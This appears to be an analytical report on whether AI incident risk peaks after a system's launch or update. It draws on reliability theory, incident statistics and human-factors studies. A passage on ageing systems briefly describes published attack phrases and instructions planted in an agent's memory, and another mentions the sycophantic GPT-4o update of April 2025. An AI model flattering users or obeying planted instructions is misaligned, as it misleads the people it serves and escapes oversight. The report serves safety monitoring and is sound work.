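# Incident risk in the first period after an AI system is launched or changed

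## The claim about early incident risk and the terms it needs

The claim about early incident risk is that an AI system is more likely to cause trouble in the first days, weeks or months after it goes into use than later, and that the risk rises again when someone changes it. The reasoning is that a new system is exposed to users, data and surrounding software that nobody tried it with. Its documentation is thin because its makers are still finding out what they need to write down. The team is often working to a launch date, and the people responsible for catching the system's mistakes don't yet know what to look for. These problems ease with time, so the risk should fall too.

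The part about untested conditions is hard to dispute. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, points out that developers mostly test in controlled settings, which cannot account for what happens in real use, and that an AI system may behave differently on two runs with the same input. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with the most advanced models, advises developers to expect to find some problems only after release.

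Tests miss problems, but that does not show when the problems will appear. They could turn up at a steady rate for years. A launch also has some protections. The developer is probably watching closely, there may still be few users, and people who distrust a new tool may check its work more carefully than they will a year later. So the claim about early risk needs data, especially since it affects when developers assign staff to monitor a system. A developer who believes in early risk will want them there in the first month, while one who thinks that systems decay will want them there in the third year.

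### Deployment, modification and the early period

Deployment means putting an AI system into real use, whether the users are the public, customers or the developer's own staff. Use by the developer's own staff and systems is called internal deployment, and it usually comes before any release. Rao and colleagues start the period after deployment once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with fifty users is a deployment even if the company has not announced it.

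Modification means any change to a system in use. New model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are the obvious case, but a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words) also counts. So does a new tool, a different configuration, an update to the serving software or a move to another setting. In one hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, a company has a long period of safe commercial use and then sharply raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. This lets people do more in an hour with the same model.

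The claim covers modifications as well as launches because a hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so all its users can have a different model by the next day without installing anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on a Thursday in April 2025 and finished the next day, without announcing it beforehand. After such an update, users have habits that fit the old version and may not know that there is a new one. Earlier test results also become less useful. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once the prompt, model, tools or workflow change, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects. A modification can be worse than a launch in one respect, because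 an update to a popular product can have millions of users on the first day, while a new product has to attract them.

Not every modification adds risk, since many are repairs. Pan and colleagues treat a software or policy change as the AI equivalent of a repair, which engineers make to reduce failures. The claim about early risk allows for this because it concerns the period just after a change, before anyone has seen whether the repair works or what else it affected.

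A system therefore has two ages, the time since its deployment and the time since its last modification. A chatbot deployed three years ago may have been modified two days ago, and much of the disagreement about early risk is about which age matters.

The early period is the time after a deployment or modification in which risk is supposedly higher. It has no standard length, and a claim about "early" risk that doesn't specify one can be made to fit almost any result. The plausible causes also take different lengths of time to have an effect. A bad configuration file can do damage within minutes, whereas a team of supervisors may need months to learn how a system fails. Every finding therefore needs a stated period, in hours, weeks or months. Even then, the same period can represent very different stages of use, because a popular chatbot may get more use in an afternoon than a specialised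 hospital tool gets in a year.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

An incident here is an event in which a system in use or under test causes harm or takes an action it should not have taken. This is wider than the usual definition. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. It calls an event that could have led to harm an "AI hazard". The wider definition includes cases where an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) gets out of its test environment without causing harm. Such events are informative about early risk, particularly inside developers, but adding them to a count that follows the OECD's definition would make the total meaningless.

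Exposure is how much a system was used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The unit depends on the system, such as conversations for a chatbot, miles for a self-driving car, device-years for a medical device, and tasks or tool calls for an agent. The choice of unit can determine whether the incident rate appears to change. If people give a coding agent longer jobs as they get used to it, incidents per job may rise while incidents per tool call stay flat, because each job now contains more calls.

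The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. A count of incidents can't replace it, because the count can fall while the risk per use rises. For example, a chatbot might have 40 incidents over 10 million uses in its launch month, and 10 incidents over 1 million uses in a later month. The count fell by three quarters, but the rate rose from 4 to 10 incidents per million uses, so each use became two and a half times as risky.

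Even that figure is less certain than it looks. According to NIST's statistics handbook *Assessing Product Reliability*, the precision of a failure rate grows with the square root of the number of failures observed and does not depend on how many units were running. If the incidents in the example are independent, counts of 40 and 10 give a 95% interval of about 1.25 to 5 for the ratio. A single company usually has far fewer serious incidents than this, so a month or two of data on one system will often be compatible with a falling, flat or rising rate.

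There is one more quantity between the harm and the record. Somebody has to notice an incident and report it. If $E$ is exposure, $r$ is the incident rate and $p$ is the share of incidents that reach the record, then the count is

$$C = E \times r \times p$$

and a count that falls after launch may reflect a fall in any of the three. Take the same chatbot, but with 10 million uses in both months. The count again drops from 40 to 10. If half of all incidents reach the record in the launch month and only one in eight does later, then 80 incidents happened in each month and the rate never moved. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha and colleagues both warn that raw counts mix these three quantities. For most AI products, outsiders know $C$ and have only rough proxies for $E$. They know even less about $p$.

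The hazard rate is a related idea that comes from reliability engineering, and it has nothing to do with the OECD's "hazards". It is the rate of failure at a given age among the units that have not failed yet:

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of the original units that have failed by age $t$, and $f(t)$ is the rate at which that share grows. If 100 of 1,000 devices fail in their first month, the hazard rate for that month is roughly 10%. If 45 of the remaining 900 fail in the second month, it is 5%. The "bathtub curve", which starts high and soon drops, plots the hazard rate against age.

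Strictly, though, the term "hazard rate" fits few AI services. NIST reserves it for items that fail once and then leave the population. For systems that people repair and put back to work, its handbook uses the rate of occurrence of failures, the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer keeps running, so it belongs with the repairable systems. The incident rate is much the same measure, with exposure in place of operating time. The hazard rate remains useful for first events, such as the time from a medical device's approval to its first recall.

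### Four readings of an early peak

If incidents seem to cluster soon after launches and updates, there are at least four ways to understand the pattern, and they lead to different precautions.

On the early-risk reading, the peak reflects a real difference in risk. The incident rate is high at first and falls as the system gets older, because people find its faults and learn how to use it. If so, incidents per use should decline with age while the reporting rules and the mix of users stay the same. The condition about users is hard to meet, since the people who try a product in its first week may include an unusual number who are trying to break it. Later updates would provide more telling evidence. If experience with a system lowers the risk, a modification in its third year should cause a smaller rise in the incident rate than the launch did.

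According to the change reading, a system's age has no effect on its incident rate. The rate jumps at each modification and then settles, so a graph over several years would show a sawtooth pattern with peaks of about equal height. Half of the original claim survives in this case, because the time after a change is dangerous and launch is the first change. But developers may well modify a system most often in its first months, and the jumps would then cluster early and look like an effect of age. Comparisons that hold either age or time since the last change constant can separate the two effects. If systems deployed in the same month have more incidents per use when they were updated recently than when they have gone unchanged for half a year, change matters. If the younger systems do worse among those that all had a comparable update last week, that is evidence for age.

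Risk may also rise as a system gets older, for two separate reasons. One is drift, a gradual change in the data, the users or the surroundings that makes a system perform worse without anyone modifying it. The other is complacency among reviewers, who may read less closely after approving hundreds of correct answers. An incident rate that climbs through long periods without any modification would support the idea that risk rises with age. Telling the two causes apart would require recording the system's own errors separately from the errors that reviewers miss, because drift makes the system produce more errors, while complacency can let more errors through even when the system produces no more than before.

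Incident dates can make early failures look like late ones. A silent failure triggers no alert, so it comes to light only through users, auditors or chance. If one begins on launch day and an auditor finds it a year later, a database that uses the discovery date will record it as a failure in a year-old system. Abraham and colleagues note that databases typically record AI incidents by the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. This error understates early risk, so an early peak that appears despite it is somewhat more convincing.

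On the reporting reading, harm per use may be no higher after a launch, and reports may peak because more people are looking. Journalists write about new products, and the developer's engineers read the logs more carefully in the first week than in the fiftieth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI, describes this attention bias in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on volunteers and news reports. More attention brings more reports, and coverage may thin out as systems become routine. Registries built on disclosure have a similar problem. The counts in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, depend on who publishes, and one independent research site supplies the largest block of records.

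If attention alone explains the early peak, the peak should be strong in news-based collections and weak or absent where the law requires a report of every event. It should also be sharper for minor incidents than for deaths, which tend to be recorded whenever they happen. The counts can also be corrected statistically. Abraham and colleagues first adjust for late reports, then divide by exposure, and finally remove the part that moves with media attention, which they can estimate from the volume of Google searches. That last step is risky around a launch because a product that really is failing also draws attention, so the correction could remove a real peak along with the false one. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of levels, which works well when the bias is constant, but attention to a new product is far from constant.

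Several of these can be true of one system. Its incident rate might jump at every update, with smaller jumps each year, and rise slowly between updates, while newspapers report only the first jump.

Each kind of available evidence covers only part of the question. Reliability theory predicts which pattern to expect under given assumptions, and studies of users and supervisors can show how people's behaviour changes with practice. Records from other industries provide incident rates based on known exposure, but for different kinds of system. Incident records of AI products cover the right systems but mostly lack the exposure data needed to calculate a rate. Case reports can trace how one failure came about, but they don't show how common such failures are.

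## What reliability theory predicts for new and changed systems

### The bathtub curve

Engineers often picture the hazard rate over a product's life as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high and falls, because units with manufacturing defects or shipping damage fail early and drop out of the group. It then stays flat for most of the product's life, when failures are random, and climbs at the end as parts wear out. Some manufacturers run new units for a while before selling them, a practice called burn-in, so that the weak ones fail in the factory.

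The full bathtub curve is less common than its fame suggests, even for hardware. Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, recalls that the United Airlines engineers Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap identified six failure patterns in 1978, only one of which was the bathtub. Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, argue that a practical hazard function is unlikely to be decreasing near time zero, where the bathtub curve falls, and they urge care with burn-in. A failure rate that rises briefly and then falls would still be compatible with their argument.

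The wear-out phase at the right-hand end of the curve doesn't apply to software. According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, software does not suffer wear-out, fatigue or other forms of degradation. A model's weights are numbers in a file, and use doesn't change them. The servers do wear out, but operators can replace them without changing the model. So if an unmodified AI system gets worse with age, the cause must lie in its data, its users or its surroundings.

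The left-hand end of the curve also needs a different explanation for software. Hardware fails early partly because some units leave the factory in worse condition than others, whereas every copy of a program is identical. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, attributes the high initial rate to component burn-in and unanticipated design problems. Software has only the design problems, which are in every copy from the first day until someone removes them. Its failure rate therefore falls only if someone fixes those problems or some systems drop out of the count.

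### A falling rate in which nothing improves

Suppose 1,000 companies install the same AI assistant. In 100 of them it fits badly with the company's other software, and the hazard rate for a first serious failure is 0.5 a month. In the other 900 it is 0.01. Both rates are constant, so no installation gets safer with age. At a constant rate $\lambda$, the share of installations without a failure after $t$ months is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The hazard rate of the whole group is the average of the two rates, weighted by the installations that remain:

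$$h(t) = \frac{0.1\,e^{-0.5t} \times 0.5 + 0.9\,e^{-0.01t} \times 0.01}{0.1\,e^{-0.5t} + 0.9\,e^{-0.01t}}$$

| Months since installation | Bad installations without a failure | Good installations without a failure | Group's hazard rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 61 | 891 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 22 | 873 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 5 | 848 | 0.013 |

After six months the group looks more than four times as safe, but only because 95 of the 100 bad installations have failed and left it. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, uses this shrinking share of weak members to explain why a group's failure rate can fall even though each member's rate stays constant, which can seem paradoxical.

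Analysts have mistaken this mixture effect for real improvement. Pooled records of air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets seemed to show a falling failure rate. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, reprinted from 1963, looked at each plane separately and found constant rates that differed from plane to plane. The planes went back into service after each repair, so "age" meant the time since the last failure. Most of the short gaps between failures came from the less reliable planes, so the long gaps came mostly from the more reliable ones.

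Pooling can even hide deterioration. *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* (Gurland and Sethuraman, 1994) gives an example in which 95% of the units have a failure rate that starts at 20 per unit of time and grows exponentially, while the other 5% have a constant rate of 1. The pooled failure rate starts to fall almost immediately, when about nine in ten units are still working. Someone with only the pooled data would conclude that the product was getting safer, although the failure rate of almost every unit was rising.

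Separating the two explanations takes data on individuals, or at least on groups with a known level of risk, because the average curve alone doesn't show how much each contributes. *The impact of population heterogeneity on the age trajectory of neonatal mortality* (Schöley, 2025) separated them for newborns in the United States, whose risk of death also drops steeply with age. A small group of frail newborns strongly influenced the average curve, while for the healthy majority risk changed rather little with age. Deaths among the frail accounted for a substantial part of the fall over the first day. Over the whole period, the fall was better explained by the risk of the high-risk groups moving towards that of the low-risk groups, so both mechanisms contributed.

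The mixture effect is weaker for AI services because it depends on failed installations leaving the group. If the vendor restarts every failed installation in its old condition, the 100 bad ones keep failing and the group's rate stays at 0.059 a month. The rate falls only if the worst-affected customers cancel. The effect matters more for statistics that count only first events, such as the time to a medical device's first recall. It also calls for a different precaution, looking for the bad installations before going live, because waiting won't improve them.

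### Reliability growth and its reset by updates

Repair is a better reason to expect a falling rate. Software engineers describe its effect with reliability growth models, and *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) calls the one that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979 the best known. A program starts with an expected number of faults, $a$. Each fault causes failures at the rate $b$, and engineers remove it as soon as it has caused one. If $m(t)$ is the expected number of failures by time $t$, then $a - m(t)$ faults remain, and

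$$\frac{dm}{dt} = b\,(a - m(t)), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m(t) = a(1 - e^{-bt})$$

The failure rate is the slope of this curve, $ab\,e^{-bt}$. With 20 faults and $b = 0.1$ a week, users meet 2 failures a week at launch. After ten weeks, the engineers have removed 12.6 faults on average, leaving 7.4, and the rate has fallen to 0.74 a week. Here the falling rate reflects a real improvement that benefits every user.

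If an update in week ten adds 8 faults, the total goes back up to 15.4 and the failure rate rises from 0.74 to about 1.5 a week. The engineers then need a little over seven weeks to get the rate back to 0.74, so the update has undone most of their progress since launch.

The early-risk reading and the change reading differ when updates are repeated. If an update with 8 new faults arrives every ten weeks, the peaks eventually settle at about 1.3 failures a week, below the launch rate of 2. If the same update arrives every four weeks, they settle at about 2.4. A three-year-old system can then be riskier after an update than it was on its first day, even though nothing in it has aged. Under this model, the risk depends on how many faults each update adds and how long the engineers have to find them.

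Practitioners describe a similar pattern. Electronic Design's *Stabilize Software Upgrades in Critical Systems* reports that the failure rate spikes at each software release, and that customers delay upgrading so that others encounter the failures first. Users of a hosted model usually can't delay in this way. Releases of a mature product tend to contain fewer new functions, and the article's author credits careful control of new functions with keeping the failure rate nearly flat for his employer's safety-certified products. This is a vendor's account of its own products, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

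The model understates the difficulty of repair. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists instantaneous and perfect fault removal among the model's assumptions. If half of all repairs leave the fault in place, then after ten weeks the rate in the example is still 1.2 a week. The Littlewood and Verrall model, described in the University of St Andrews' *Reliability growth models*, allows a repair to introduce new errors. It also assumes that repairs improve reliability less over time, because the faults most likely to cause failures tend to show up first. Under this model, the rate would drop quickly after launch and then level off while many rare faults remained.

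Some systems don't become more reliable. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* found no growth in 4 of 14 data sets, and growth typically ended a quarter to half of the way through the total test time. Assuming growth in advance is therefore risky, but the usual models do so. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a study of outages in machine-learning services, notes that these models describe only how reliability grows. So an analyst who fits one to a system's failures assumes, before looking at the data, that the failure rate isn't rising.

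Slow detection can also make the early record look reassuring. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) gives a variant of the Goel–Okumoto model for cases where people report failures late or one fault masks another:

$$m(t) = a\left(1 - (1 + bt)\,e^{-bt}\right)$$

With the same 20 faults and the same $b$, the detection rate starts at zero, rises for ten weeks to a peak of 0.74 faults a week, and then declines. Users may run into faults from the first day, but reports of them would increase only gradually.

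### Why testing misses rare failures

Testing removes the common failures before launch and leaves the rare ones. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations contains no such case with probability $(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$, so it has only about a 10% chance of finding one. If the chatbot then has 50 million conversations on launch day, about 500 will contain the failure. If traffic is even, the first should come about three minutes after launch.

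A specialised tool with the same fault and 1,000 conversations a day would produce its first case after about 100 days on average. The fault is equally frequent per conversation in both products, but the developer of the busier product would classify it as a launch problem, while the tool's developer would find it in the fourth month.

In this example, the failure rate stays at 1 in 100,000 from the first day until somebody repairs the fault. Scale explains why a launch brings out many failures that nobody had seen before, but later use is safer only if the developer acts on them. Scale can also raise the failure rate per use. According to *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services, most bugs cause failures in proportion to traffic, but some let a request damage data that later requests will read. Failures from these bugs can grow faster than traffic.

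A test without any failures still gives some information. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 10,000 clean conversations the bound is 1 in 3,300, which would allow 15,000 failures among the 50 million conversations on launch day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean conversations, and they must resemble the conversations real users will have.

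The rule covers a failure that the testers know how to recognise. A developer also wants to know how likely users are to meet a kind of failure that has never come up. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the share of observations that are so far the only one of their kind. If 40 of 1,000 test sessions each showed a failure type that appeared just once, the chance that the next session brings a new type is about 4%. But a developer who keeps checking this figure and stops testing the first time it looks low enough will stop too early more often than the stated confidence allows.

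*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a new failure type that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that this chance is below some value $u$. The gambler wins a little after each session without a new type and loses more after a session with one. If the true chance is $u$ or more, the odds don't favor the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. So if the money does grow 20-fold, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below $u$.

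One test used real sessions of coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified the failures and helped sort them into 538 types. The chance that a session would bring an unseen type of failure started at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. Certifying that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, partly because the failures were sorted so finely.

The paper also contains the best theoretical support for the claim about early risk. Li and colleagues prove that as sessions accumulate, the chance of encountering a new type of failure never rises and eventually approaches zero. The proof assumes that tasks keep coming from the same distribution. It covers only unseen types of failure, so known failures can continue at their old rate. It also doesn't account for severity, and a failure too rare to appear in any realistic test may be the most damaging.

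### How well the models fit AI

Hardware engineers can often treat failures of separate units as independent, but copies of an AI model share all their faults, so a prompt that defeats one copy is likely to defeat the others. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, which undermines the common idea of having one agent check another. If an agent makes an error in 10% of tasks and an independent checker misses 10% of errors, errors get through in 1% of tasks. If the checker misses the same errors that the agent makes, the figure could approach 10%. A bad fault at launch therefore reaches every user at once. A repair does too, and in that respect a hosted model fits the reliability growth model better than software that each customer has to update.

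The theory's assumptions about repair fit AI systems less well. Goel and Okumoto's model assumes that engineers remove each fault they find without changing anything else. An AI model's behaviour depends on a huge number of weights together, so retraining it to correct one behaviour can alter others. Retraining therefore looks more like the uncertain repairs in Littlewood and Verrall's model, which have some chance of making the system worse. Adding a filter or taking away a permission is closer to removing a single fault, but it blocks the bad result without removing the tendency that produces it.

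Repairs are also harder to confirm in AI systems, because their output often varies between runs. The National Academies treat software failures as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so an engineer can check a repair by replaying the failing case once. If an AI system used to give a dangerous answer to a prompt in 1 run out of 100, then by the rule of three, the engineer needs about 300 clean runs of that exact wording to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower.

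The largest mismatch is that the models assume constant use. Google says past reliability can predict future reliability if either nothing about the service changes or its operators can confidently describe every change and allow for the uncertainty it adds. Developers of a general-purpose AI system can hardly meet either condition, since users keep finding new uses for it. In the growth model's terms, $a$ increases whenever a new use exposes another fault, even if the developer has changed nothing.

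Few field datasets on AI systems record how much the systems were used, but Pan and colleagues analyse one that does, covering self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The number of times cars left autonomous mode per mile driven fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, and showed no clear trend at Waymo or Zoox. So reliability growth occurs in AI systems, but not consistently. However, leaving autonomous mode is not the same as crashing, and changes in routes or fleets could account for part of the trends.

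### Why risk can rise with age

An AI agent that has worked well for a year usually gets more to do. Its owner may connect it to the payment system or let it act without asking first, and reviewers may be checking its work less closely. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. If the agent makes half as many errors as at launch, but a typical error is five times as severe, the risk is two and a half times as high. Widening permissions is a modification, so this is technically a risk of change, but it builds up with age because owners grant permissions to agents with good records. Such a record comes from the narrower job and provides little evidence about the wider one.

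Failure rates estimated from random tests don't hold when attackers are involved, because attackers don't pick conversations at random. A phrase that makes a chatbot misbehave might come up by chance once in 100,000 conversations. After someone discovers and publishes it, anyone can cause the failure at will, and random tests can't put an upper limit on how often that happens, however many the system passes. The longer a system stays the same, the more time attackers have to study it. Pan and colleagues also describe planted instructions whose effects can persist after the original content has disappeared, so an old agent that keeps a memory between tasks may still be affected by attacks that a new one has never been exposed to. But developers also learn from attacks and block the ones they know about, and theory alone doesn't establish whether they learn faster than attackers do.

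Drift is the closest software equivalent of wear-out. The inputs may change, as when a tool built for specialists gains a wider public, or the right answers to the same questions may change, for instance after a new law. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, which the model presents as current and a technician then follows. No single component appears to have failed, and an alert for technical errors would probably not go off. If the surroundings change gradually, cases like this become more common without a sudden rise in incidents that would point to a cause.

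Repair and drift can operate together. Take the system with 20 faults again, leave out the updates, and suppose that drift adds 0.02 to the weekly failure rate every week:

$$\lambda(t) = 2e^{-0.1t} + 0.02t$$

The rate falls from 2 failures a week to a low of about 0.66 in week 23, then climbs back to 2 after roughly 100 weeks. This is a bathtub curve, even though the system has no parts to wear out. A study would find that risk falls with age if it covered only the first five months, and that it rises if it covered only the second year. The developer can counter the drift by retraining the model on recent data, but retraining is itself a modification that introduces new faults.

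## Studies of people learning to use and supervise a system

Retraining a model can lower its error rate and still leave its users worse off. Reliability models count the errors a system makes, but when a person reviews the output, the harm depends on which errors that person catches. A reviewer who has learned where the old version tends to fail may check the wrong parts of the output after an update.

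### Updates that break what users have learned

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied online workers who judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. The workers could accept an AI system's recommendation or work out each answer themselves. The system's mistakes followed a pattern in the objects' features, so attentive workers could learn when to overrule it. Partway through, the researchers switched to a more accurate system. For some workers, the new system made mistakes only where the old one had. For others, it also failed on objects that the old one had handled well. The second kind of update hurt the joint performance of worker and system, even though the system had improved.

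A made-up example shows how this can happen. A tool classifies 1,000 cases, and its old version gets 100 wrong. All 100 are among the 200 cases of a type that the user has learned to check by hand. If the user gets every checked case right, no error gets through. The new version gets only 50 cases wrong, but 30 of them are among the 800 that the user accepts without checking. The tool's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the number of errors that get past the user rises from 0 to 30.

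Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it stays right wherever the old version was right. They measure compatibility as a share:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

In the example, the old version is right in 900 cases and the new one is right in 870 of those, so $C$ is about 0.97. A fully compatible update scores 1. The score doesn't count the errors an update fixes, so a version that changes nothing also scores 1.

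On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods didn't produce compatible updates. They propose retraining with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. The user in the example would be better off with a version that made 70 errors, all in the familiar place, than with the one that makes 50.

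An incompatible update does the most damage to experienced users, because newcomers have no old habits to unlearn. That supports the change reading of early incidents, since the jump in risk needn't shrink as the system gets older and could grow as habits become firmer. How long the added risk lasts depends on feedback. The new errors in the example affect about 1 in 27 of the accepted cases, so a user who hears about every mistake would probably notice the problem after a few dozen cases, while a user who never hears about them could go on accepting them for years.

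### Updates to language models

Research on language models mostly counts "negative flips", answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the number of these flips divided by the number of answers the old version got right. This is $1 - C$, or 3.3% in the example above. The paper also tests whether signals available while a model is running help predict which answers will flip, and as its title indicates, none does so for all models and tasks. A provider might therefore know that an update will make 3% of the correct answers wrong without being able to warn users which ones.

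Counting negative flips misses some changes that matter to a reviewer. Summaries and other long texts are rarely just right or wrong, and a new version can replace one bad answer with a different bad answer. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on making updates compatible, extends the measure to such cases, arguing that a model that can't improve on an answer should at least stay consistent with what its users expect. For example, if an editor routinely adds the dates that a summarising tool leaves out, that routine won't catch dates that the next version makes up.

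People don't reliably adjust their trust after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that just telling users about an update can help restore trust after a failure. But restored trust isn't always deserved, and a notice that doesn't describe the new errors gives a reviewer little help in spotting them. OpenAI later acknowledged that its release notes for the April 2025 GPT-4o update had said too little about the changes.

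Expectations also carry over from one task to another. In the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who rated an AI system 10 points higher after one task began the next with expectations 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks were unrelated. So when a company moves a trusted system to a new kind of work, its staff may review the output less closely than they would review an unfamiliar system's.

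These studies measure what models get wrong and what people believe about the models. They don't establish how often updating a language model causes people to let more harmful errors through, an effect Bansal and colleagues demonstrated with a much simpler system.

### How quickly trust and understanding settle

The most detailed studies of people getting used to an automated system concern drivers. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) studied adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Fifteen drivers with no experience of ACC read the owner's manual and drove the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all levelled off after the fifth drive (185 km or 3.5 hours of driving), and none declined afterwards.

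Their progress followed the power law of learning, under which every doubling of practice removes the same fraction of the remaining difficulty. In its simplest form,

$$y_n = y_1\,n^{-b}$$

where $y_n$ is the difficulty in session $n$. If $b$ were 0.5, the difficulty would fall to 45% of its starting value by the fifth session but only to 32% by the tenth. If mistakes by new users follow a similar curve, they should drop steeply at first and then fade slowly.

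Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers tended to forget the limits of ACC that they had read about in the manual but never encountered. If such a limit comes up once in every 50 hours of driving on average, the chance of meeting it in the first 3.5 hours is $1 - e^{-3.5/50}$, or about 7%. The other 93% of drivers would settle on a level of trust without having seen this failure, and many would have forgotten the warning by the time it occurred.

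People tend to cope worse with an automated aid's first failure than with later ones, usually because they weren't expecting it. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (ACC), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) tested how users and non-users of ACC reacted when the system failed. They found that drivers had adapted to ACC in ways that made them respond worse. Drivers' reactions were influenced by their mental model of the system (what they thought it could and couldn't do), but not by their trust in it. This suggests that telling people exactly where a system fails is more useful than telling them to be careful.

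The first-failure effect only partly fits the claim about early risk. Common failures will surprise most users in the first weeks, but a rare one may not surprise anybody until the third year. An update that introduces a new kind of failure gives every user another first failure, however long they have used the system.

The first description people get of a system also affects how they see it, at least for a while. In one simulator experiment, 51 drivers received one of three accounts of an adaptive cruise control system: a realistic one, an idealised one that left out its possible failures, or one that also warned of failures that never happened. They then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks. According to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on in-vehicle automation, even drivers with wrong ideas about the system came to understand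 it more accurately with experience. The idealised account raised trust at first, but trust then fell steadily as drivers ran into unexpected limits. A launch campaign that leaves out a product's weaknesses puts its first users in much the same position.

Ordinary owners seem to learn less than the participants in these experiments. AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) reports that new owners may understand driver assistance better after six months, but that they still had gaps compared with drivers whose strong understanding came partly from a short hands-on training session. A small group of overconfident drivers also emerged. Trust can therefore settle within hours, while the knowledge that should support it is still incomplete after six months. If the same is true of AI products, users' comfort is a poor sign that the early period has ended.

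### Complacency among supervisors

Supervisors can also become less attentive as they gain experience. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand, and were supposed to notice any system malfunctions that an automated monitoring routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

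After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than those whose routine kept changing in reliability. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. A steady level of performance, whether good or bad, apparently made people stop checking. In a further test where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

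In this experiment, complacency appeared within the first half hour, although it is often treated as a problem of old and trusted systems. It can therefore add to risk on launch day, especially if the reviewer has other work to do. Four short sessions can't show whether it gets worse over months. The experiment does suggest that modifying a system might briefly make supervisors more alert by breaking the steady pattern, if they notice the change.

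According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects both novices and experts, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also describes automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that an automated aid doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias. It occurs in teams as well as in individuals, so adding a second reviewer may help less than a manager expects.

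A slow decline in reliability is particularly hard to catch. Tan et al. describe systems whose reliability drops without any signal, so operators have to infer the change from a few errors while they work. They cite earlier research in which passive monitoring made people slower to take over after a failure. Drift in an AI system creates this situation, because errors become more common after a long good record has given reviewers a reason to relax.

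### Drivers new to and familiar with automation

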